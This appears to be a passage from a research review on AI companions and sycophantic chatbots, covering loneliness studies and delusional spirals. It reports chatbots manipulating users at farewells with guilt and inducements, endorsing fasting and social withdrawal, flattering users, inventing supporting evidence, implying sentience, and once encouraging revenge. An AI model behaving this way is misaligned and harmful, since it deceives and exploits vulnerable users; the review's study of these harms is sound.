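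De Freitas compares AI companions with others people become attached to, such as celebrities and friends. A celebrity seems to have an inner life but doesn't write back, while a friend writes back but is sometimes busy or critical. A companion always answers and reliably validates what the user feels. It can also appear to need looking after, so a user may stay out of concern for it as well as for comfort. De Freitas cites research in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

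Companion app companies earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they generally do better when people come back often and stay longer. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT subscriptions, but ChatGPT's users can get what they came for and leave, while someone who comes to an app for company has no natural stopping point.

A companion's character may matter less than it seems. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 companion users to talk once a week to a generic chatbot that the researchers had built. From the third week, participants began to see it more as they saw their own companions. People who are used to a companion may carry much of that relationship over to a plain chatbot.

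### Support for the wrong things

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* tested Replika with messages from a language model playing nine invented users. These users had conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. The conversations followed 25 scenarios, most of which steered toward something risky. An AI grader, which agreed with human labels about 87 percent of the time, judged 15.2 percent of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful.

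Almost all the harm came from replies that supported or mirrored the user, and hardly any came from hostility. These supportive replies made up about 91 percent of the total, and roughly one in six was harmful. Only two of the 150 or so replies that stayed neutral, changed direction or set a limit were harmful. Support was most dangerous when the invented user announced a risky plan, and 72 percent of the supportive replies to such plans were harmful. For example, when a user with an eating disorder planned to go a whole day without food, Replika promised to help her stick to the plan "no matter what".

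In the depression scenarios, none of Replika's replies to active suicidal thoughts were harmful, but 47 percent of its replies to a user withdrawing from other people were. One harmful reply read, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A safety test limited to dangerous replies to suicidal users would have passed Replika and missed the encouragement to withdraw.

Each of these scenario rates is based on only about 30 replies, and the researchers chose the situations because they were dangerous. The overall rate of 15 percent is therefore weak evidence about ordinary conversations on Replika. With the same procedure, the rate on Character.AI was 35.7 percent, again mostly from supportive replies. No real people took part, so the study identifies replies that could do harm but doesn't measure their effect on users.

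### When a user says goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the app a last chance to keep them there. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12 to 23 percent of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

The researchers audited six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye. The companions used one of six manipulative tactics in 37 percent of the 1,200 farewells. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"). Others offered something to stay for, such as a selfie the companion had supposedly just taken. In role-play, a companion might grab the user's wrist. Five of the six apps used such tactics. The sixth, a wellness app called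 Flourish, did not. The researchers had included it as a contrast because it is a public benefit corporation and did not sell premium add-ons.

They then tested similar replies on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by as much as 14 times. Someone who gets an ordinary goodbye has little reason to write again, so even a large multiple may amount to only a few extra messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a final experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others.

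These replies are part of the apps' default style, since nobody had asked for them and nothing had malfunctioned. The audit can't show whether the companies instructed the models to keep users talking or whether the behavior came from training. It does show one way a companion's style can serve the company at the user's expense, because the tactics prolonged conversations that people had already decided to end and were not enjoying.

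### Evidence that companions relieve loneliness

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from another team led by De Freitas. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured people's loneliness before and after they spent 15 minutes in one of five ways, including chatting with an AI companion. The companion ran on a version of GPT-3 instructed to be interesting and very talkative.

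| How people spent 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Chatting with the AI reduced loneliness slightly, about as much as chatting with another person did (*d* = 0.25 and 0.24). The drop after watching YouTube was not statistically significant, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

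The companion's value depends on which condition it is compared with. Doing nothing meant sitting for 15 minutes without a phone, a person or a pet, which few lonely people would choose. The human partner was a stranger on a paid research platform, typing in a chat window, and a friend might have helped more. The advantage over YouTube was less than 4 points, and the groups were small. The researchers also analysed only 227 of the 601 people they had recruited. They excluded 305 for failing a comprehension check, although the results held when they put those people back in. Most of the others they excluded had realised that their supposedly human partner was an AI.

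In another experiment, people talked to a companion every day for a week, while a control group did not. Loneliness fell after the daily chats, but the benefit did not accumulate from one session to the next, according to De Freitas's later review.

Another experiment compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very basic chatbot. Feeling heard explained people's relief from loneliness better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. So the attentive manner that could make people dependent on a companion also accounts for much of the benefit.

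The review cites two other benefits. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, but even a few such cases would weigh heavily against a small average loss of well-being. In a six-week trial that De Freitas co-wrote, college students who received a wellness companion had better well-being at the end than those who did not.

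### A chatbot or a fellow student

In a comparison lasting longer than 15 minutes, the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn and her colleagues randomly assigned university students to text a supportive chatbot, text another randomly chosen student or write in a journal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that loneliness fell most among those who texted another student, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

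De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may have had no memory of earlier chats. Both could have biased the comparison. But having met someone is part of what makes human company valuable, since a fellow student can become a friend and introduce other friends. The results of the two experiments are compatible, because a chatbot may match an anonymous stranger for 15 minutes and still do worse than someone the user might see again.

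Dunn's group has also found that AI can bring people together. They asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have, and half of them prepared for it with an AI. Those people were more likely to have the conversation than people who had used the AI for something unrelated. If the woman in the birthday example had asked a chatbot how to begin a call to her sister, she might have been more likely to make it.

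### Three weeks of Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 people who finished the 21-day study, the two groups did not differ significantly at the end in loneliness or in social health, a measure that includes satisfaction with friendships and a sense of belonging. The Replika group wanted company more than the word-game group after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

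With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial would usually detect only an effect of about *d* = 0.45 or more. The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found with a sycophantic chatbot was less than half that size. The null result therefore makes a large, rapid effect of Replika unlikely in either direction, but a small one is still possible.

The abstract gives more emphasis to another finding, that people who thought of Replika as more humanlike, for example as having feelings or consciousness, also reported that it had affected their relationships more (ρ = 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that this may be a cause for concern. But the effects these people reported were mostly positive, and their social health scores were no different. They may have benefited in ways the scale didn't measure, or people who are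 fond of Replika may credit it with benefits it didn't bring.

Four weeks after the trial, 22 percent of the Replika group said they had used it since, compared with 62 percent of the word-game group who said they had kept playing. People who had no particular wish for a companion evidently found Replika easy to give up.

### Which came first

Most longer studies follow people who chose to use a companion, and lonely people are more likely to make that choice. This can make companions appear to cause loneliness even when they don't. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 30 percent of the lonely people and 10 percent of the others start using a companion. Of the 140 users, 60 (43 percent) are lonely, compared with 140 (16 percent) of the 860 non-users. Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though using a companion hasn't changed anyone's loneliness.

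The companion app could even be helping and still look harmful in a survey. If 10 of the 60 lonely users stopped being lonely because of it, 36 percent of users would still be lonely.

The same difficulty affects *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI about their life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. Those who used the app mainly for companionship had lower well-being (β = −0.48, 95 percent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was larger among people who used it intensively or confided in it a lot. People with fewer friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use it mainly for companionship, as one would expect if loneliness came first.

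Intensive use in general went with higher well-being. This offers limited reassurance, because the measure of intensity reflects how much the app means to people as well as how often they use it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people who took pride in their use or found it meaningful tended to do well. The article's headline goes beyond the survey's evidence. Zhang and colleagues questioned people only once, so they could not see whether anyone's loneliness worsened, and they found no evidence that the link between companionship and well-being depended on the size of someone's social circle.

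### Following the same people for a year

A panel study questions the same people several times, which allows researchers to check what changed first. In its simplest form, the analysis uses two equations:

loneliness next time = *a* × loneliness now + *b* × chatbot use now + everything else

chatbot use next time = *c* × chatbot use now + *d* × loneliness now + everything else

If loneliness leads people to chatbots, *d* should be positive. If chatbots make people lonelier, *b* should be positive, even among people who started out equally lonely. Both can be true at once. More refined versions compare each person with their own average, so that someone who is always lonely and always a heavy user does not distort the result.

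Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, applied this approach to adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the sample had 2,149 people, of whom 979 completed all four surveys over 12 months, and that 26 to 30 percent were using chatbots socially at any one time. Social use included asking for advice about life decisions as well as seeking company.

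People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who increased their social use of chatbots also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Lower scores on a broader measure of social connection also predicted more chatbot use, but more use did not predict lower scores.

Dunn suggests the results differ because the broader measure captures a stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatting would hardly alter. She expects any changes to be fairly subtle. Alternatively, the link with isolation may be partly chance, since it rests on a single question and the analyses were exploratory. Folk and Dunn also urge caution.

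As in the ChatGPT trial, something that changed during the study could have affected both chatbot use and loneliness. The surveys covered large events such as a break-up or a move, none of which predicted more chatbot use, but the surveys could have missed a slowly fading friendship. De Freitas also points out that the study did not compare chatbot use with any non-AI activity. People who spent more time on video games or social media might have become lonelier too.

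### Less time with other people

If AI companions make people lonelier, the most likely reason is that they take up time people would have spent with others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked for this in *Living with AI Companions* (September 2026). They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, about half of whom had been on the platform for more than a year, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later.

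People who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (β of about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives the size of the proposed route:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

So a user whose intensity was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, a tenth of what researchers usually call a small effect. The figures for using the chatbot as a companion and for confiding in it were similar.

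Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, a year after the first. The measures of chatbot use and well-being in this calculation also come from the second survey, so the calculation can't show which of the three changed first. Intensity of chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. It predicted only that people would still be using chatbots intensively, which was associated with slightly lower well-being.

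Only 37 percent of participants returned, mainly because many had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and lighter use than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences as far as their data allowed.

### A year of Reddit posts

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared what people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a forum about Replika, rather than using questionnaires. They matched 1,984 Replika users with people who had written in similar ways and shown similar signs of distress beforehand. Some of the matched users posted about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, some about voice assistants such as Alexa, and some about no AI. Automated classifiers estimated how many posts expressed loneliness or suicidal thoughts.

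One of their analyses, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users:

extra change = (after − before for Replika users) − (after − before for the comparison group)

This removes fixed differences between the groups, along with anything that affected both equally, such as a general rise in gloomy posts.

| Comparison group | Loneliness: relative difference | Loneliness: extra change | Suicidal thoughts: relative difference | Suicidal thoughts: extra change |
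|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 91% | 0.58 points | 52% | 1.39 points |
| Voice assistant users | 106% | 0.58 points | 28% | 0.95 points |
| No AI | 63% | 0.44 points | 38% | 0.61 points |

The extra changes are measured in percentage points of all posts. Language about loneliness roughly doubled relative to some of the comparison groups, but the increase was only about one post in 200. Any real increase in suicidal thinking would still be serious. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which Yuan and colleagues count as a favourable sign.

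The comparison with ChatGPT users is the most useful because it suggests that Replika users differ from people who take up chatbots in general, though the app may not be the reason. The "before" period ends with a person's first post in a Replika forum, and some people had probably used the app for months by then. People who join such a forum also have more occasion to write about loneliness, and some may join because they are upset about a change to their companion. Matching on the whole previous year could miss a crisis that began shortly before someone joined.

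### Staying and leaving

Dependence is easier to recognise when people try to stop. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Intensity of use best predicted who would continue, and each additional standard deviation nearly doubled the odds. People who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than others. But among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbot as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217, so some people evidently start for other reasons and later come to see the chatbot as a companion.

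The young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study explain why leaving an AI partner can be hard. They said their AI partners had improved their well-being, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills. Some had become more confident about waiting for a human partner who would treat them well. But participants also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit, and said it had left them less interested in dating people. Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interviews. After a break-up, people often went back to the companion or came to see the relationship differently. Chen and Hiniker recruited mostly from online communities about AI companions, so they would have had trouble finding people who had tried one and lost interest.

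## How agreement builds up false beliefs in long conversations

Some people develop false beliefs that upend their lives after weeks of chatting with a chatbot. In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) recounts his case and cites almost 300 others documented by the Human Line Project, a support group.

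Journalists call such episodes "AI psychosis". A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite conflicting evidence, while psychosis is broader and can also include hallucinations and disorganised thought. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes a minority of users who drift toward delusions over days or weeks. Others lose sleep or withdraw from people even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe.

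Torres first used the chatbot for ordinary office work, and it later advised him to take more ketamine. Such advice is a rare failure, but it is harder to say how much the agreeable replies in between contributed.

### A belief that comes back as the next prompt

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) proposed a feedback loop in *Technological folie à deux*, which takes its title from the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. In their loop, the user states a belief, and the chatbot affirms it and adds to it. The user becomes more certain and says so. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, which now includes the enlarged belief, so it affirms and adds to that too.

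Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues went to lunch without him and that it felt deliberate. The chatbot replies that being left out hurts and that he should trust his instincts. The next day he reports that two of them stopped talking when he walked in, and the chatbot agrees that this could be a pattern. On the third day he asks who is behind the pattern, and it suggests a few people who might have something to gain. A reviewer who saw only one of these replies might well approve it, but in three days the conversation has gone from a missed lunch to who might be plotting against him.

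Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by having two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talk to each other about an upsetting event at work. One copy played an employee with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, ranging from feeding the paranoia to asking questions. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation is evidence that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid partner, but a model playing an employee doesn't reliably show how people react.

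### Three agreements

A person doesn't need to reason badly to be misled in this way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can be written in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(chatbot agrees if the idea is true) / P(chatbot agrees if the idea is false)

Say the man gives the plot a 10 percent chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thinks the chatbot is three times as likely to agree if the plot is real as if it isn't. The first agreement raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. The second raises them to 9 to 9, or 50 percent, and the third to 27 to 9, or 75 percent. Two more agreements would take him past 96 percent.

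His arithmetic is correct, but his assumption about the chatbot is wrong. If it would have agreed whether or not his idea was true, the ratio is 1 and he should still be at 10 percent. If it agrees with 90 percent of true ideas and 80 percent of false ones, three agreements should raise his belief to only about 14 percent. Even that is too high, because the calculation treats the replies as independent when all three rest on his own account of events.

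Many people probably make a similar mistake, since few participants in the quarrel experiments noticed the approving chatbot's slant. Dohnány and colleagues write that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. If the man had treated each agreement as nine times as likely if the plot was real as if it wasn't, two replies would have raised his confidence in the plot from 10 to 90 percent. People with psychiatric conditions are also lonelier on average, so they may have fewer friends to offer a different explanation of the lunch.

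### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether sycophancy could mislead even a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The user wants to know whether something is true, such as that vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided, at 50 percent. In the simulations it is true. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random according to her current belief. If she gives the falsehood a 30 percent chance, she voices it 30 percent of the time.
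2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. With probability π, the chatbot flatters her by reporting whatever evidence best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random, truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief.

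The chatbot isn't designed to persuade her of any particular claim. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if she becomes at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Each piece of evidence changes a trusting user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she must hear at least 12 more pieces for the falsehood than against it. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of π, first with a user who trusted the chatbot completely, and then with one who knew it might flatter her. They also tested a chatbot that could select evidence but not invent it.

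| | User trusts the chatbot | User knows it may flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent evidence | Spirals increase with π, reaching 50% when it always flatters | Far fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot when π is 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Chatbot reports only true evidence | Fewer spirals than with invented evidence, but more than with an impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1 | Fewer than for a trusting user, but more than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 |

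Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused some spirals, but fewer than a chatbot that invented evidence to please a trusting user.

The truthful chatbot is the surprising case. Suppose it always flatters and the user trusts it. When she voices the falsehood, the chatbot can find real evidence for it unless both pieces point to the truth, so she hears support for the falsehood 1 − (3/5)² = 64 percent of the time. When she voices the truth, she hears support for the falsehood only if both pieces point that way, which happens (2/5)² = 16 percent of the time. If *p* is the chance she currently gives the falsehood, then

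chance that the next piece supports the falsehood = 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) = 0.16 + 0.48*p*

At *p* = 0.5 this figure is 40 percent, the same as with an impartial chatbot. When *p* is above about 0.71, the figure exceeds 50 percent, and the true facts she hears then tend to push her further from the truth. One-sided facts had a similar effect in the political experiments described earlier.

A warned user estimates how often the chatbot flatters her (π) during the conversation. If it flatters her most of the time, she notices, discounts what it reports and stays undecided. This is why spirals became less common again once π reached 0.6 for a chatbot that invents facts. If the chatbot flatters her less often, she finds it useful enough to keep listening. Flattery is also harder to detect when a chatbot selects true facts than when it invents them, so the truthful chatbot was more dangerous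 for a warned user.

In this model, warnings and fact-checking both help, but even together they don't solve the problem. Real users may benefit less from a warning than an ideal reasoner would. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both carried on even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

The model leaves out much that protects people. Its user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, and she begins undecided, whereas most people would start out thinking it very unlikely that they live in a false universe. Someone who gave that idea a 1 percent chance would voice it in only one round in a hundred, and the chatbot would affirm her disbelief in the others. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer in every version of the model, without changing how the versions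 compare. The model is therefore better at explaining how an undecided person might come to a false belief than how someone comes to take a wild idea seriously.

The simulation also shows why average effects can mislead. Even when the chatbot always flattered and could invent evidence, half the trusting users never became 99 percent sure of the falsehood, and many simulated users quickly became confident of the truth. So Conlon and Schwardmann's reassuring average doesn't rule out a few people becoming much surer of a false belief they already leaned toward.

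### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined real chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They obtained some of the logs through the Human Line Project and kept only those that showed signs of delusions. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. Half the conversations had about 14 messages or fewer, but some were very long, which raised the average to 82.

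About half the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. The researchers wrote 28 codes for things that users and chatbots did and had Google's Gemini apply them to every message. On a test sample, Gemini matched the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time.

Chatbots showed at least one sign of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of their messages, or more than 80 percent according to the paper's introduction. Both figures overstate the problem, because one of the signs is summarising what the user has said, which a good counsellor also does. Summaries appeared in 36 percent of chatbot messages. More worryingly, 37.5 percent of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. One chatbot told a user that an insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes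 multibillion-dollar IP". Moore and colleagues often saw a chatbot rephrase what the user had said, extend it, and then call the user unique and the idea momentous. Dohnány and colleagues had already described this pattern of affirming and adding.

In 21 percent of their messages, chatbots also claimed or implied that they were sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both write such messages and stay longer. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

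A few replies would have failed any safety test. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts: a third of cases by one count and 17 percent by another. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

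Moore and colleagues had no logs from people who chatted just as much and stayed well. Without such logs, nobody can tell whether these chatbots were unusually sycophantic or gave the same praise to many people who weren't harmed by it.

### What keeps a delusion going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from 19 users. These appear to be largely the same logs, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Mehta and colleagues used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, which 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' did. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how a delusional message from either side affects later messages from both. For the chatbot,

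log-odds that its next message is delusional = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α sets the starting level, z₁ keeps a running count of the user's delusional messages, and z₂ does the same for the chatbot's own. A matching equation predicts the user's next message. The counts fade with each turn:

z now = exp(−λ) × (z before + new delusional messages)

A large β means a delusional message has a strong effect, and a large λ means the effect fades quickly. The two middle columns of this table show the effect of a single delusional message, calculated from the fitted averages. The last column gives the average influence, in log-odds, of all earlier messages at any point in the conversations.

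| Influence | Odds of delusion in the next message | Odds in the third message | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | × 3.5 | × 1.1 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | × 1.1 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 1.09 |

Mehta and colleagues found that a user's delusional message has the largest immediate effect, more than tripling the odds that the chatbot's reply will be delusional too, but this effect almost vanishes by the third reply. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional messages fades much more slowly, and because the chatbot kept producing them, their effects accumulated. On average, the combined effect roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply, which makes the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages the main pathway.

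Sycophancy, the usual explanation, may bring a delusion into the conversation, but the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages seems to do more to keep it there. If so, a chatbot that stopped giving in to its user could still persist in an error it made 20 messages earlier.

Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots influenced users or only echoed them. Their statistical model fitted the data much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user (χ² = 2,988, with 3 degrees of freedom). A chatbot's delusional messages therefore help to predict what the user will write next, even after accounting for what the user has already written.

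The fact that one message predicts another doesn't prove that it caused it. If two parties are discussing a faster-than-light engine, both will probably keep sounding delusional until somebody changes the subject, regardless of who is influencing whom. The labels could also exaggerate how long the effects last. The model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it, so one delusional message may have affected the labels of those that followed. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that other factors could explain the pattern. An experiment would give stronger evidence of cause, but deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

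### What psychiatrists have found in medical records

People who donate their logs to a study of chatbot harm are not typical users, and Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses for them. Medical records avoid some of this selection bias. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and 20 likely misspellings. They found 38 patients whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, including 11 with delusions. Another 32 seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their condition. One of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots appear to help strengthen delusions, and that people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should be cautious about using them.

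Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ran a larger search, looking for AI keywords in health records, after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI. They describe the search in a preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they identified 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use among 215,712 mental health patients seen between December 2022 and April 2026, or 0.013 percent.

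The chatbot worsened existing symptoms in 64 percent of the 28 cases and rarely set off new ones. In 21 percent, the chatbot was the object of the delusion. Because 61 percent of the patients were in their first episode of psychosis, many of those whose symptoms it worsened may have had no earlier diagnosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them.

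Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with the roughly 16 expected if cases had been spread evenly over the study period. The excess is consistent with a sycophantic model doing more damage, but many more people were also using chatbots by then.

The psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of such patients at his hospital in Boston, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). His experience is consistent with Vanderbilt's numbers, because 28 cases in just over three years is about eight a year across a large medical centre, and an individual psychiatrist there might see none.

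The true number could be higher, because this kind of search finds only chatbot use that someone recorded, and some people never reach a clinic. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate covers people outside clinics but includes anyone who was already ill.

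### Cause, accelerant or record

People have long had delusions about the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues cite a classic 1919 paper on patients who believed that a machine was controlling them, in some cases through invisible wires. Vanderbilt's records include another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no evidence of having used it. For them, AI was only the subject of the delusion. Some chatbot users' transcripts may likewise record an illness that would have developed anyway.

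Unlike an imaginary machine, a chatbot can answer. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that three versions of ChatGPT all often answered inappropriately when researchers gave them prompts written to sound psychotic. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks after he began antipsychotic medication, he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His psychosis had come first, so the chatbot could not have started it, but it may have helped keep it going.

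The best evidence that a chatbot can start a psychosis comes from individual cases, which usually have other possible causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chatbot reassured her that she wasn't crazy. But she had also been sleeping very little, and had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. In a substance-induced case, a chatbot had confirmed a patient's delusions during a manic episode, but the clinicians did not consider the chatbot the main cause.

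"AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Strict proof is lacking, but the clinical records, the logs and the formal models all make it plausible that a chatbot's agreement strengthens delusions in people who are already becoming ill. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people is much weaker.

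In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who treated the 26-year-old woman, calls it a "chicken and egg" problem. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their medical records. If both are dated, the researchers could check whether symptoms appeared before or after the chatbot began agreeing with the patient.

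## How small common harms compare with rare severe ones

Clinicians at Vanderbilt found 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbots in just over three years, each of them serious. The month-long trials found slight changes in attachment and social satisfaction which, if they also occur outside the trials, could affect millions of people. Comparing harms this different means multiplying four quantities:

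total harm = people exposed × extra share affected × severity × duration

The extra share is the share of users with a problem minus the share who would have had it anyway. As Tappin argued, it therefore depends on what people would do without the chatbot. Researchers who measure the burden of disease rate severity from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). If duration is in years, the result is the number of healthy years lost.

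Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot's style makes 40,000 people in every million slightly too attached to it, with a severity of 0.01. If the attachment lasts a month, the loss is 40,000 × 0.01 × 1/12, or about 33 years. That is less than the 50 years someone might lose by dying at 30. If it lasts two years, the loss is 800 years, equal to 16 such deaths. Nobody has measured the severity or duration of the effects of a chatbot's default style, so anyone who makes this comparison has to guess both.

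### Many people at small risk

In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 and over had at least 18 times the risk of mothers under 30. But they had only 1 percent of the babies and 13 percent of the cases, so a programme that tested only them would have missed most cases. Mothers under 30 had 78 percent of the babies and 51 percent of the cases.

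In 1981, Rose described what he called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for more of the total harm than heavy drinkers because there are so many more of them. Helping the people at highest risk is still more intuitive because they seem most likely to benefit. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* calls this the "individualising pull" of prevention.

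A harm that affects nearly everyone is also hard to detect. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot writes in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that if everybody had smoked the same amount, researchers comparing individuals would not have identified smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Likewise, if all popular chatbots are about equally agreeable, comparing users will mostly show who is susceptible. To find the effect of the style, researchers have to vary it, as the trials did, or compare whole populations.

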